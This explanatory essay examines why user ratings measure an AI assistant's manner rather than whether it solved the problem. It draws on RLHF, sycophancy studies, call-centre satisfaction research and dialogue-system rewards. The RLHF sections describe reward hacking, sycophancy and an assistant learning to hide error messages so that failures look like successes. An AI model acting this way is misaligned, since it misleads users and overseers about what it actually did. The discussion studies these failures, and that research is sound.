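# When feedback forms score how an AI assistant behaved but not whether it solved the problem

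## What a feedback form can and cannot record

An AI assistant is a program, such as ChatGPT, that answers questions and carries out tasks in conversation. The companies that run these programs collect ratings from users, who click a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button under an answer, pick the better of two answers, or fill in a short survey when the conversation closes. Paid raters do much the same in bulk. Some companies only monitor the scores, but others train on them so that the next version produces more of whatever scored well, which makes it very important what the scores measure. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on the main training method, illustrates the risk with an April 2025 update to OpenAI's GPT-4o that made it flatter users to an extreme degree.

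A rating can reflect the assistant's *manner*, which includes its tone, warmth, politeness and confidence, as well as the length and layout of its answers. It can also reflect the *outcome*, which is whether the assistant did the task or solved the problem, or the *perceived outcome*, which is what the rater believes about the outcome when giving the rating. For example, a user's laptop keeps losing its wireless connection. The assistant is kind and clear, the setting it suggests seems to work, and the user clicks thumbs-up. The next morning the connection drops again. The manner and perceived outcome were both good, but the assistant had not solved the problem.

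An assistant's manner matters in its own right. Lambert compares two replies to a person panicking about a presentation, one brusque and one sympathetic, and the sympathetic one would help most people in that position more. But a score for manner becomes a problem when people treat it as a score for results.

### Three ways to miss the outcome

A feedback form can't show whether the assistant solved the problem if it has no question about it. "How friendly was the assistant?" covers only manner. A thumbs-up button is hardly better, because each user decides what the thumb refers to and the form doesn't record that decision.

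Many people also cannot know at the end of a conversation whether their problem was solved, although that is the right question to ask them. The tax office may not have replied yet, or nobody may have run the new code on a difficult input. The form therefore records only the perceived outcome, and a later survey would be more accurate.

Sometimes the rater never finds out whether the assistant solved the problem, so delaying the form won't help. For example, a user who is given the wrong date for a historical event may believe it for life.

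Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, tried to count failures that leave no trace in the user's behaviour. They took 100,000 English conversations from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT logs from 2023 and 2024, and used newer language models to check each one for failures. The models found failures in 62,557 conversations. In 79% of those, the user gave no overt sign that anything had gone wrong. Another 12% were visible and 9% were mixed. One common pattern is the "silent mismatch", in which the assistant pursues a plausible goal that is not the user's. Another is the "confidence trap", in which the assistant gives a wrong answer with complete confidence and the user accepts it.

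The 79% figure is based only on what appears in the logs, and it probably overstates how often users are fooled. The most frequent pattern is the "walkaway", an abrupt and unexplained end to the conversation, and many users who walk away have presumably seen that the answer was useless. In 63% of the conversations, the user sent only one message and so had no later turn in which to complain. Among longer conversations, the invisible share falls to 50%. Potts and Sudhof later put 2,000 of the old single-message requests to four newer models. Failure rates fell from 41.7% to under 10%, and most of the remaining failures were still invisible, but this result is weak evidence because an exchange of one message and one reply gives a failure little chance to become visible.

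Some users say nothing about a failure because they noticed it and left, and others because they never noticed it. This difference matters to anyone who gathers ratings, since the first group would have clicked thumbs-down if asked and the second thumbs-up. The size of each group must depend on the task. Potts and Sudhof found visible failures most strongly associated with software development, where users tend to be experts who can spot a mistake and will say so.

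### From ratings to a trained assistant

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the best-known way to use ratings to change how an assistant behaves. As Lambert describes it, trainers start with a language model that already follows instructions. They then collect human judgments, most often by showing a person two answers to the same request and asking which is better. They use these judgments to train a second model, the *reward model*, which gives an answer to a request a single score predicting how well people would like it. Finally, the assistant writes many answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the assistant to make high-scoring answers more likely. Researchers call the assistant at this stage the *policy*, meaning a rule for choosing what to say or do next. Its training uses the reward model's predictions rather than new human ratings.

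The usual reward model rests on a short formula. If two answers have scores r₁ and r₂, a person prefers the first with probability

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂)),

and training finds the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. Only the difference between scores matters. Suppose, then, that two answers are alike except that one is right and the other wrong, and that raters cannot tell. They choose each about half the time, the best-fitting difference is zero, and the policy earns the same reward for either. Nothing in the training pushes it towards the right answer.

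A faint signal of correctness is not much better than none. If raters pick the correct answer over the incorrect one 55% of the time, and the warm answer over the curt one 75% of the time, the fitted reward differences are ln(55/45), about 0.20, and ln(75/25), about 1.10. Warmth then adds more than five times as much reward as correctness. Trainers usually subtract a penalty to limit how far the policy drifts from the model they started with, but warmth still adds more reward than correctness.

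All of this describes *impression-based reward*, a training signal based on how an answer looked or felt to a rater. *Outcome-based reward* is based on a check of the result, such as a passed test or a changed database record. Trainers can use it where such a check exists, as in much of mathematics and programming.

In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) formally model what happens when raters see only part of the assistant's work. They point out that a ChatGPT user can rate an answer without seeing the web pages the assistant read. In their model, the rater forms a belief about what happened from what they can see, and judges by the expected value under that belief. RLHF then maximises this believed value instead of the true value.

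In Lang and colleagues' simplest example, an assistant installs software and the rater reads only a log. The assistant can add an instruction that discards error messages. If the rater takes a log with no error message to mean that the assistant never attempted the step, a hidden failure scores better than a visible one, and if the rater is trusting enough, RLHF trains the assistant to hide failures. If the rater is too suspicious, the assistant instead learns to prove that it did the work by printing long logs that the rater would rather not read. Lang and colleagues call the first fault deceptive inflation and the second overjustification. They prove that whenever the policy RLHF favours differs from the truly best policy, it shows at least one of these faults. The proof assumes that raters choose in line with their beliefs, with some random error, which Lang and colleagues regard as optimistic.

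Such faults are generally called *reward hacking*, which means raising the measured reward without doing what its designers meant it to encourage. User ratings most obviously encourage *sycophancy*, a form of reward hacking in which the assistant tells users what pleases them at the expense of what is true or useful to them. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) found sycophancy in all five assistants they tested, then looked for a cause in the human judgments used in such training. People were more likely to prefer an answer that matched the user's views. Both people and reward models sometimes preferred a convincingly written sycophantic answer to a correct one.

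Later work has narrowed that explanation. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) re-examined three collections of human preferences, taking into account whether the user's claim deserved agreement. Preferred answers were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common, and the largest margins often appeared where agreement was warranted. The pressure towards agreement varied with the topic, the validity of the claim and how the ratings were collected.

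### The economists' version

Economists had already encountered this problem in designing pay. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) begins with a dispute about paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while critics expected them to stop encouraging curiosity, creative thinking and good writing and to focus on the basic skills on the test.

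In the model, an employer (the principal) hires a worker (the agent) who divides effort between tasks. The employer cannot see the effort, only noisy measures of some of the results, and pays a fixed sum plus a bonus for each unit of measured performance. Suppose the worker finds an hour on either of two tasks equally burdensome. The worker then spends each hour wherever the bonus is larger, and works at both tasks only if the bonuses are equal. An unmeasured task has no bonus, so any bonus on the measured task draws all effort away from the unmeasured one. If the employer badly needs both, the best contract is a fixed wage with no bonus, even if one task can be measured perfectly. This works because Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people will do some work without a bonus and will divide it as the employer asks.

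Their main example is a building contractor whose client can measure whether the work finishes on time, but not courtesy, attention to detail or helpful advice. The same mathematics applies to a form about friendliness, except that courtesy now earns the bonus and the building work goes unmeasured.

Whether to reward the measured task depends largely on whether it competes with the unmeasured one. Holmstrom and Milgrom also consider tasks that help each other, where effort on one makes the other easier and a bonus on the measured task becomes more attractive. Which case applies to an AI assistant is an open factual question. A polite greeting doesn't make a good answer worse, but when a user is proud of a plan that will not work, the pleasing reply and the useful one may be different.

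Two later papers apply the argument to AI, and both assume that the qualities compete for limited resources. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove that if optimisation converges, every quality left out of the reward ends at its minimum, because until then the system can trade a little of that quality for more of something rewarded. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, allow for an assistant that has partly absorbed its designers' real aims. Evaluation drives a share λ of its behaviour and those aims drive the rest. An unmeasured quality then keeps only 1 − λ of its proper weight, a smaller fraction than any measured quality keeps, and the assistant puts too little into it. Wang and Huang conclude that reward hacking is structural and that no patch will remove it, but their proof shows only that some shortfall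 exists. If λ is small, the shortfall may be too small to matter, and the only way to find out is to measure it.

The economists' remedy has rough counterparts in training. A company can leave a rating out of the reward. It can also raise the penalty that keeps the policy near its starting point, which works somewhat like a smaller bonus.

This general pattern is popularly called Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) quotes his original wording, that a regularity found in past statistics "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The better-known version, "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", is Marilyn Strathern's, from 1997. Goodhart's wording is more useful here. Friendly service and solved problems may well go together before anyone trains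 on friendliness, perhaps because careful staff are good at both. If a company sees this correlation and then rewards friendliness, it puts pressure on the regularity it relies on.

### A worked example

Suppose assistant A is warm and solves 60 of the 100 problems people bring to it, while assistant B is curt and solves 80 of 100. B is the better assistant for anyone who wants a problem solved. Whether a feedback form shows this depends on its questions and on what users notice.

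A form about friendliness favours A. If the form instead has the question "Was it solved?" at the end of the conversation, users answer yes when their problem is solved or when they haven't noticed a failure. If users notice half the failures of both assistants, A gets 60 yeses from users whose problems it solved and 20 from users who missed a failure, for a total of 80, while B gets 80 + 10 = 90. Both totals are too high, but B correctly ranks first. If warmth hides failure, so that users notice only 25% of A's failures and 75% of B's, A gets 60 + 30 = 90 and B gets 80 + 5 = 85. The worse assistant then scores higher on a question about results.

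| What the company measures | A (warm) | B (curt) | Favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friendliness | higher | lower | A |
| "Was it solved?" at the close; users notice half of all failures | 80% yes | 90% yes | B |
| "Was it solved?" at the close; users notice 25% of A's failures and 75% of B's | 90% yes | 85% yes | A |
| A check of the result a week later | 60% solved | 80% solved | B |

If an assistant solves a share s of problems and users notice a share n of its failures, the share of yeses is 1 − n(1 − s). With these solving rates, A gets more yeses than B when n is more than twice as high for B as for A. The share of failures that users wrongly call solved, 1 − n, is the *false positive rate*. In the case where warmth hides failure, it is 75% for A and 25% for B.

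The formula also shows that training on the answers would push A more toward persuading users that it had succeeded than toward solving more problems. Users miss three in four of A's failures, so turning a failure into a success adds only a quarter of a yes on average, while persuading a user who would have noticed the failure to answer yes adds a whole one.

The calculations assume that nobody whose problem is solved answers no. This may overstate B's score because of the *halo effect*, the tendency for a rater's general impression to affect how they score separate qualities. If a tenth of the people B helped were annoyed enough to answer no, its 90% in the even-handed case would drop to 82%, barely above A's score.

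All of these numbers are invented. The cases that follow test whether real ratings are closer to the calculation in which people notice failures equally often whatever the assistant's manner, or to the one in which they miss so many of a pleasant assistant's failures that they rate the worse assistant higher.

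## Call centres: satisfaction surveys and first-contact resolution

Call-centre managers were comparing ratings with solved problems long before AI assistants existed. No algorithm adjusts human agents after every score, so call-centre data give some idea of how ratings relate to results before anyone optimises hard for either. Companies now apply versions of the same measures to AI support agents.

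The rating is usually a *customer satisfaction score* (CSAT). After a call or chat, the company sends a short survey with a question such as "How satisfied were you with the service you received?" and a scale that usually runs from 1 to 5. It then reports the average score or the share of customers who chose the best answer (the "top box"). Customers decide for themselves what "service" covers, so when a friendly agent has to refuse a refund, one customer may give a low score because of the refusal while another gives full marks for the agent's friendliness.

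Some surveys combine the answers to separate questions into one score. JD Power, a market-research company, scores customer support on five factors, including the representative's courtesy, promptness in communicating and the timeliness of the solution. In a combined score, courtesy can partly make up for a slow solution.

### Three ways to count a solved problem

*First-contact resolution* (FCR) is the share of customer problems that agents solve in the first contact. Companies care about it partly because repeat calls are expensive. ICMI's *First Call Resolution*, a guide from a training organisation for contact centres, gives the example of a centre that handles 100,000 calls a month at $10 each. If 30% of them are repeat calls, the centre spends $300,000 a month on repeat calls.

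The cheapest way to measure FCR is to have agents tick a box if they think they solved the problem. ICMI's *The Link Between Customer Satisfaction and First Contact Resolution* recommends monthly audits of a sample of these records. Audits are useful because a low FCR rate can make an agent look bad, which discourages honest answers, as Ham (2017), a consultant on customer surveys, points out. Ham also describes a window company that replaced a badly fitting screen with one made to the same wrong measurements. The company may well have considered the case closed when it ordered the replacement. Months later, after it had stopped answering the customer's messages, it told a complaints body that it had resolved the matter.

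A company can instead ask the customer whether the problem was solved, usually in the same survey as the satisfaction question. This removes the agent's conflict of interest, but it measures only whether the customer thinks the problem was solved. The remaining method uses the company's records instead of anyone's opinion, and counts a problem as solved if the customer does not make contact again within a set number of days. It therefore also counts problems as solved when customers give up and stop calling.

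These methods can give different results for the same call, as the invented cases below show. In each, the customer answers the survey right after the call, and the company checks for repeat contacts over the next seven days.

| What happens | Agent's log | Customer's answer | No repeat contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new setting restores the internet connection, which fails two days later; the customer calls again | Solved | Solved | Not solved |
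| The agent explains that a late parcel is on its way; it arrives four days later | Solved | Not solved | Solved |
| The agent gives useless advice; the customer gives up and changes provider | Solved | Not solved | Solved |
| The agent corrects a bill; the customer calls the next day about something else | Solved | Solved | Not solved |

Matching repeat calls by topic would correct the last case. A longer window would include more late failures but also more unrelated calls, and a window of any length would miss customers who left instead of calling back.

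Companies also differ in which contacts they count. ICMI defines gross FCR as the number of problems solved at first contact divided by all contacts. Net FCR first removes contacts that no agent could have solved remotely, such as those about broken hardware. If a centre receives 1,000 contacts, solves 600 at first contact and could never have solved 200 of the rest remotely, its gross rate is 60% and its net rate is 75%. ICMI prefers the net rate, which is fairer to agents. But the net rate excludes 200 customers whose problems were not solved, and some of them will still fill in the satisfaction survey.

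### Customers who do not answer

Many customers ignore these surveys, and those who reply may not be typical. A support agent once emailed Ham instructions that took several hours to carry out. The survey arrived immediately, with a question about whether the problem was solved. Ham could not honestly say yes and thought a no would make the agent look bad, so gave neither answer. The instructions later proved accurate, but the survey did not record the success because the company sent it too early.

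Missing replies can greatly distort the reported resolution rate, even when every customer who replies is right about the outcome. Suppose a centre solves 800 of 1,000 problems, or 80%. If 5% of customers with solved problems reply and 15% of those with unsolved problems do, the company gets 40 yeses and 30 noes, and reports that it solved 57%. If the reply rates are 10% and 5% instead, it gets 80 yeses and 10 noes, and reports 89%.

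A company can avoid this difficulty by tracking only changes in scores, as long as the same kinds of people reply each month and the bias therefore stays constant. An agent who becomes much warmer could change who replies, perhaps because grateful customers take the trouble to respond or because annoyed ones no longer feel the need to complain.

### How closely satisfaction follows resolution

Consultancies usually describe the link between first-contact resolution (FCR) and satisfaction as very strong. ICMI calls FCR the most important driver of satisfaction and describes a "strong cause-and-effect relationship" between the two, but its evidence is a comparison of service desks at one time. This can't establish cause, since a well-run desk may have both better-trained agents and better products to support. A popular industry rule, that each 1% improvement in FCR brings a 1% improvement in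 satisfaction, comes from a consultancy. Academic studies of call centres have found a much looser relationship.

Feinberg, Kim and colleagues (2000), in *Operational determinants of caller satisfaction in the call center*, tested 13 measures that centres routinely collect, including waiting time, length of call and staff turnover. Seven correlated with satisfaction, according to a later review by Rekilä (2013), *A study of the factors influencing customer satisfaction and efficiency*. But Feinberg and colleagues concluded that only the share of calls closed on first contact and the share of callers who hung up before reaching anyone had a significant influence, and that this influence was weak. Feinberg, Hokama and colleagues (2002), in *Operational determinants of caller satisfaction in the banking/financial services call center*, found that neither measure predicted satisfaction at banks.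 Joia (2011) did find a significant relationship between first-contact resolution and satisfaction in centres serving a Brazilian telecommunications company.

The most detailed figures are from Malaysia, where Abdullateef, Mokhtar and Yusoff surveyed 168 call-centre managers for *The mediating effects of first call resolution on call centers' performance* (2011). The managers looked up their centres' 2009 customer surveys and placed the top-box results for satisfaction and FCR on a seven-step scale, from below 40% of callers to above 90%. Centres with higher FCR had higher satisfaction (p = 0.029), but FCR and two measures of how the centres managed customer information together explained only 6% of the variation in satisfaction. Abdullateef and colleagues put the corresponding figure in the 2000 study by Feinberg's group at 5%. They suggest that much of the rest depends on things outside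 the agents' control, such as product quality and company policies.

If the 1%-for-1% rule held in these data, a centre one step higher on FCR would be about one step higher on satisfaction, because the managers used the same scale for both measures. The estimate was 0.225 of a step, with a standard error of 0.103, so one full step is far outside the plausible range. Rough reporting by managers would tend to lower the estimate, so the true figure may be higher, but these data don't support the rule. The managers also took their FCR figures from customer surveys, so even this modest relationship is between satisfaction and *perceived* resolution.

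Feinberg's group and Abdullateef and colleagues compared whole centres, which can hide a strong effect of solving a caller's problem on that caller's score. Their results therefore don't show that callers hardly care whether an agent solves their problem. Suppose callers give an average score of 4.5 when their problem is solved and 2.5 when it isn't. A centre that solves 70% of problems then averages 3.9, and one that solves 80% averages 4.1. If average scores also differ by half a point between companies because of prices or product quality, the gap of 0.2 will be hard to see.

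Surveys of callers suggest that resolution matters a great deal to them. D'Ausilio (2007), in *First Call Resolution and Offshoring Study Results*, summarises a survey by the consultancy CFI Group in which almost a fifth of callers hung up with their issue unresolved. Of these, 43% said they would definitely leave the company and another 25% were not sure. Angry callers do not always carry out such threats, but these answers would be hard to explain if callers did not care about resolution.

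Individual calls are the right level to look at when training on ratings, because training rewards one answer over another. It would be useful to check whether a single agent's solved calls score higher than that agent's unsolved ones. This removes differences in how pleasant agents are, but not differences between problems. Most forgotten passwords will be among the solved calls, while most disputed bills will be among the unsolved ones, and customers disputing a bill were unhappy before they rang. To isolate the effect of solving the problem, a company would have to compare calls about equally difficult problems from similar customers.

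### The halo effect in service surveys

Froehle (2006) used a large survey of customers served by telephone, email or online chat to see which qualities of an agent were associated with satisfaction. In all three channels, customers were more satisfied when agents were thorough, knowledgeable and prepared. Courtesy, professionalism and attentiveness had no significant effect, which surprised Froehle because researchers had traditionally thought them important in face-to-face service.

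This finding suggests that satisfaction surveys reward more than charm, but customers cannot directly see how thorough or well prepared an agent is. A caller whose problem goes away may decide afterwards that the agent was thorough, and so may a caller who likes the agent. This halo effect makes the separate answers on a survey less independent than they look, and it could inflate the apparent importance of thoroughness. Similar scores for several qualities also make it hard for a statistical model to separate their effects, so the results cannot easily show that courtesy has no effect. Courtesy may also have been so common that it could not explain much of the variation in satisfaction.

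The halo effect can also influence callers' answers about whether their problem was solved. In the CFI Group survey, callers who believed the centre was outside the United States rated their experience 26 points lower on a 100-point scale. The resolution rate was 45% for agents whom callers found hard to understand and 88% for agents who spoke clearly. D'Ausilio reports the survey's explanation that offshore agents were worse at solving problems. Misunderstandings that prevented a solution probably do account for some of the gap. But some callers may have been readier to call a problem unsolved because they disliked the conversation, and others may have guessed that the centre was abroad because the call had gone badly.

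A company could separate these explanations with data it already has. If unclear agents solve fewer problems, their customers should ring back more often than the customers of clear agents. If customers only report fewer solutions because they disliked the call, both groups of agents should have similar rates of repeat calls. The comparison needs a record of the result that is independent of the survey, which more survey questions can't provide.

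### Sympathy and visible effort

An agent's manner can matter to a company even when it does little to solve the customer's problem. In *Call center satisfaction and customer retention in a co‐branded service context*, Keiningham, Aksoy and colleagues (2006) studied members of a large American non-profit organisation who had bought insurance offered jointly with another company and had complaints serious enough for the call centre to escalate. They compared survey answers with records of who stayed, which is better than asking people whether they intend to leave. Members who perceived more empathy in the call were less likely to leave the organisation, but no aspect of satisfaction with the call predicted whether they kept the insurance.

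Sympathetic agents may have protected callers' attachment to the organisation without restoring their opinion of the insurance they had rung about. However, the sample was only 88 people from a single organisation, so any effect on their opinion of the insurance may have been too small to detect. Still, the organisation had a sound commercial reason to reward empathy, whether or not the calls solved anyone's insurance problem.

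Sympathy does not always raise satisfaction, however. In *Frontline Problem-Solving Effectiveness*, Marinova, Singh and Singh (2018) analysed 102 encounters between airline staff and passengers with missed flights, lost bags and similar trouble, filmed for a television series at British and American airports. They divided the encounters into 373 short segments and used word lists to score how much of the employee's talk was "solving work", such as explaining and investigating, and how much was "relational work", such as apologising and empathising. Research assistants judged the passengers' satisfaction, moment by moment, from their faces, posture and gestures.

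Solving work was associated with greater satisfaction, and the link grew stronger as the encounter went on. It had no detectable effect in the opening segment, when the employee was usually still finding out what was wrong. Relational work weakened the link when there was a lot of it. When employees did much more of it than average, solving work had no detectable effect on satisfaction at the beginning, middle or end. Displays of positive feeling, such as smiling, had a similar effect. Marinova and colleagues argue that people under time pressure want the employee to get on with the problem, and that more sympathy than is customary begins to seem like a distraction.

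Television producers had trimmed each encounter to ten minutes or less, and passengers who know they are on camera may not behave naturally, so Marinova and colleagues also ran an experiment. They played short recordings of an employee dealing with a lost bag or a missed flight to 568 people who had flown in the previous two years. The amounts of solving work and relational work varied, but the customer got the same result in every version. The listeners rated how satisfied they would have been.

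When the employee did little relational work, more solving work raised the satisfaction score by 0.78 for the lost bag and 0.94 for the missed flight. When the employee did a lot of relational work, the gains fell to 0.21 for the bag, too small to distinguish from zero, and 0.44 for the flight. Relational work didn't raise satisfaction in either situation. When the employee was already doing a lot of solving work, adding relational work lowered the score by about 0.4. The employee had the same number of words in every script, so some of this loss may have occurred because sympathetic phrases took the place of other things listeners wanted to hear.

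In this experiment, satisfaction rose because the employee visibly worked on the problem, although the customer ended up no better off. Marinova and colleagues regard this as good news for companies, which can please customers even when no good solution exists. For someone using the score to measure results, visible effort is a second source of error alongside warmth. An assistant trained on such scores could learn to list options and describe its efforts whether or not any of them helped.

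More recent work suggests that the effect of warmth depends on the customer and the timing. In *How Frontline Employees' Relational Communication in Online Service Interactions Drives Customer Satisfaction*, Grewal, Ludwig and colleagues (2026) analysed a company's online service chats and ran four experiments. They found that agents should match the customer's level of warmth, focus on the task first and become warmer as the chat goes on. They also expect warmth to be more welcome once the agent has shown competence. The advice on timing conflicts with the airport study, in which heavy relational work did more harm as the encounter went on, perhaps because the passengers were dealing with staff face to face and under time pressure. In both settings, more warmth does not always raise satisfaction scores. An agent who learned from enough scores would learn when and with whom to be warm, and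 Grewal and colleagues recommend software that helps staff do this.

### Ratings of teachers and results in later courses

A stronger test of whether ratings reflect results would assign people to staff at random, collect ratings at the time and check the results months later. Carrell and West (2010), in *Does Professor Quality Matter?*, found nearly these conditions in the records of 10,534 students at the United States Air Force Academy. The Academy assigns students to professors at random in compulsory courses, which prevents good students from seeking out good professors as they can at most universities.

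The introductory calculus course was particularly suitable. All professors followed the same syllabus and gave the same exams. One professor marked a given question for every student, so a lenient marker could not favour one class. All students, including those who planned to major in the humanities, then had to take courses that depended on calculus, such as physics and aeronautics. Carrell and West could thus estimate how much each calculus professor affected students' scores both in calculus and in the later courses.

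Students gave higher ratings to professors whose classes did well in calculus. Carrell and West ranked the professors by their ratings for helping students learn. This ranking had a correlation of 0.36 with the professors' ranking by calculus results and −0.31 with their ranking by results in later courses. The professor whose students did worst in later courses ranked sixth in the ratings and seventh for calculus results.

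The wording of the question made little difference. Carrell and West report six items from the evaluation form, on matters such as clear organisation, the professor's knowledge and the course as a whole. Higher scores on each went with better calculus results and worse later results, including scores on "Amount you learned in the course", which is about as direct a question about the outcome as a form can have.

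Carrell and West offer some possible reasons. Students of less experienced professors did better in calculus and worse afterwards, perhaps because these professors kept closely to the exam material, which all the professors saw in advance. More experienced professors may have taught a broader course that was harder at the time. Students with a disappointing calculus grade may also have worked harder later to make up for it, in which case the later results do not show better teaching.

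The size and certainty of the effect both call for caution. A professor one standard deviation better than average, by either measure, improved students' scores by only about 5% of a standard deviation. The negative relationship between ratings and later results was statistically significant at the 5% level for three of the six items and only at the 10% level for the other three, including the one about the amount learned. Carrell and West also could not establish that professors who raised calculus scores generally lowered later ones, because their main estimate of that relationship was slightly negative but indistinguishable from zero. It is safer to conclude that high ratings did not predict better later results than that they predicted worse ones.

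The students' ratings rose with their immediate calculus results, so they weren't rewarding charm alone. Similarly, a customer who fills in a survey at the end of a call knows whether the agent was clear and made an effort, and whether the internet connection is back. The satisfaction score reflects some of both, but much less of whether the connection will last the week. To find that out, a company has to ask again later or check whether the customer called again.

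## Telephone dialogue systems trained on task success or on satisfaction

In the late 1990s, researchers began training systems to handle simple telephone enquiries, such as requests for train times. These systems often misheard callers, so at each turn they had to choose between asking for something new, confirming what they had heard and searching the database. In reinforcement learning, a system tries different choices and learns to favour those that earn the most reward. Researchers could reward a completed task or a satisfied caller, and some trained otherwise identical systems on each, which makes the effect of the reward unusually easy to see.

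### The PARADISE formula

Walker, Litman and colleagues, in *PARADISE* (1997), combined the success of a call and the effort it took into one score:

Performance = α × N(κ) − Σ wᵢ × N(cᵢ)

Here κ (kappa) measures task success, and each cᵢ is a cost, such as the number of turns or the number of utterances that correct misunderstandings. N converts each measure to standard deviations above or below its average, so that α and the other weights, wᵢ, are comparable. Researchers ask people to use the system and fill in a satisfaction survey, then use linear regression to find the weights that best predict the survey scores.

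Kappa compares the details exchanged in the calls, such as the departure city and time, with the correct details for each task:

κ = (P(A) − P(E)) / (1 − P(E))

P(A) is the share of details that were right, and P(E) is the share that would be right by chance. A kappa of 0 means no better than chance, and 1 means perfect. Walker and colleagues illustrate this with invented figures for two train-timetable systems. System A checks what it has heard by asking separate yes-or-no questions and gets 79.5% of details right. System B includes its checks in its next question and gets 59% right. For both systems, 7.9% would be right by chance, so kappa is 0.777 for A and 0.555 for B.

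They then invented satisfaction scores for 16 callers. In the fitted formula, success had a weight of 0.40 and corrections 0.78. A's callers needed 27 correcting utterances on average and B's needed about 10, so A's performance score was −0.44 and B's was 0.44, even though A got more details right. The difference was not quite statistically significant, and the data were only an illustration, but the example shows a weakness in PARADISE, which measures success objectively but weights it only by how much callers' satisfaction depends on it. If callers often fail to notice wrong answers, the regression will give success a low weight.

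The weights also depend on who the callers are. *Survey on Evaluation Methods for Dialogue Systems* (Deriu, Rodrigo and colleagues, 2019) describes a later test on 544 real dialogues with three systems. The formula explained about half the variation in satisfaction in dialogues not used to fit it. But weights fitted to novices explained only 4% of the variation among experienced users of one system.

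### Judging success without knowing the goal

Researchers can calculate kappa only if they know what the caller wanted, which they do in an experiment because they set the tasks. *Optimizing Dialogue Management with Reinforcement Learning* (Singh, Litman and colleagues, 2011) describes using such an experiment to train NJFun, an early AT&T system that suggested things to do in New Jersey. The researchers gave 54 employees six tasks each, such as finding a winery near Lambertville that was open in the morning. NJFun had two options in each of 42 situations. For example, it could open with "How may I help you?" or tell the caller to name an activity. Callers also rated each call "good", "so-so" or "bad", but the researchers chose task completion as the reward, and the trained system completed more tasks.

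When members of the public call, the system has no independent way of knowing their goals. It could ask them whether they got what they wanted, but Su, Vandyke and colleagues (2015), in *Learning from Real Users*, warn that callers may not cooperate and that their ratings are inconsistent. Paid testers are given a set task, but the researchers estimate that testers didn't follow it exactly in at least a fifth of calls. A check against the task could then record a failure even though the system had provided everything the tester asked for. The group had previously dealt with this by discarding every call in which the check and the tester disagreed.

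Su and colleagues instead trained a neural network to predict success from the course of the conversation. At each turn, the network received the most likely meaning of the caller's words, the system's current estimate of what the caller wanted, the system's reply and the turn number. The training conversations came from a program that simulated a caller with a known goal, so the researchers could label each one correctly. The simulated caller always stated its requirements in full, so a conversation succeeded if the system supplied what the caller asked for. With 18,000 training conversations, every version of the network labelled more than 93% of new ones correctly.

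The researchers then used paid testers to train one system with the network's judgments and another with checks against the set tasks. Each learned from 500 conversations, but the second system needed about 850 to get 500 in which the check and the tester agreed. In 600 further conversations, testers gave the network-trained system an average quality score of 3.94 out of 5, against 3.77 for the other. They reported success in 89.5% of its conversations, against 84.9%. These differences are small enough to be chance, but training with the network's judgments worked about as well as training with checks that required knowing the task.

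Both scores, however, measure the *perceived* outcome. Even the quality score came from the question "Do you think this dialogue was successful?" The network also relied on the system's estimate of what the caller wanted, so it would probably count a call as successful if the system misrecognized "Thai" as "Chinese" with high confidence and found a good Chinese restaurant.

### Rewarding the quality of the conversation

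In *Domain-independent User Satisfaction Reward Estimation for Dialogue Policy Learning* (2017), Ultes, Budzianowski and colleagues based the reward on *interaction quality* instead of task success. Interaction quality is a rating of how well a conversation is going, from 1 (extremely unsatisfied) to 5 (satisfied). Three experts had rated every turn in 200 recorded calls to Let's Go, a bus information service in Pittsburgh. Expert ratings vary less than callers' own, and Deriu and colleagues report a correlation of 0.66 between the two in a laboratory study.

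Ultes and colleagues trained a model to predict the experts' ratings from signs such as speech-recognition failures and repeated questions. The model had no information about what the caller wanted. Ultes (2020), in *Improving Interaction Quality Estimation with BiLSTMs*, replaced it with a neural network whose predictions were within one point of the experts' rating 94% of the time, then compared two rewards:

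Success reward = −T + 20 if the task succeeded, or −T if it failed

Satisfaction reward = −T + 5 × (quality − 1)

T is the number of turns, so both rewards favour short conversations. A perfect quality score earns the same 20 points as a completed task. Two invented calls show how far the rewards can differ:

| Call | Turns | Quality | Success reward | Satisfaction reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clumsy success | 10 | 2 | −10 + 20 = 10 | −10 + 5 = −5 |
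| Smooth failure | 6 | 5 | −6 + 0 = −6 | −6 + 20 = 14 |

If conversations often went smoothly but failed at the task, a system trained on satisfaction could learn to hold pleasant conversations that end with the wrong restaurant. Ultes tested this with simulated callers looking for restaurants, hotels and laptops, at three rates of misunderstanding. In each cell below, the first figure is for the system trained on success and the second is for the one trained on satisfaction. Quality is the neural network's estimate.

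| Domain | Success (%), no errors | 15% errors | 30% errors | Quality, no errors | 15% errors | 30% errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge restaurants | 100 / 99 | 97 / 96 | 94 / 90 | 3.68 / 3.83 | 3.45 / 3.63 | 3.22 / 3.30 |
| Cambridge hotels | 98 / 99 | 96 / 93 | 86 / 87 | 3.33 / 3.44 | 3.14 / 3.14 | 2.79 / 3.02 |
| San Francisco restaurants | 98 / 98 | 90 / 84 | 71 / 78 | 3.13 / 3.37 | 2.85 / 3.01 | 2.46 / 2.78 |
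| San Francisco hotels | 97 / 98 | 88 / 89 | 83 / 80 | 3.17 / 3.36 | 2.77 / 3.17 | 2.70 / 2.87 |
| Laptops | 98 / 99 | 89 / 92 | 80 / 77 | 3.28 / 3.41 | 2.92 / 3.17 | 2.79 / 2.92 |
| All | 98 / 98 | 92 / 91 | 83 / 82 | 3.31 / 3.48 | 3.02 / 3.20 | 2.78 / 2.97 |

Average task success was almost the same with either of Ultes's rewards. The satisfaction reward led to significantly lower success in only two of the 15 comparisons, San Francisco restaurants with 15% errors and Cambridge restaurants with no errors. The loss in the Cambridge case was one point. The satisfaction reward also produced higher quality scores, but these are less informative because the network that estimated quality had also supplied the reward.

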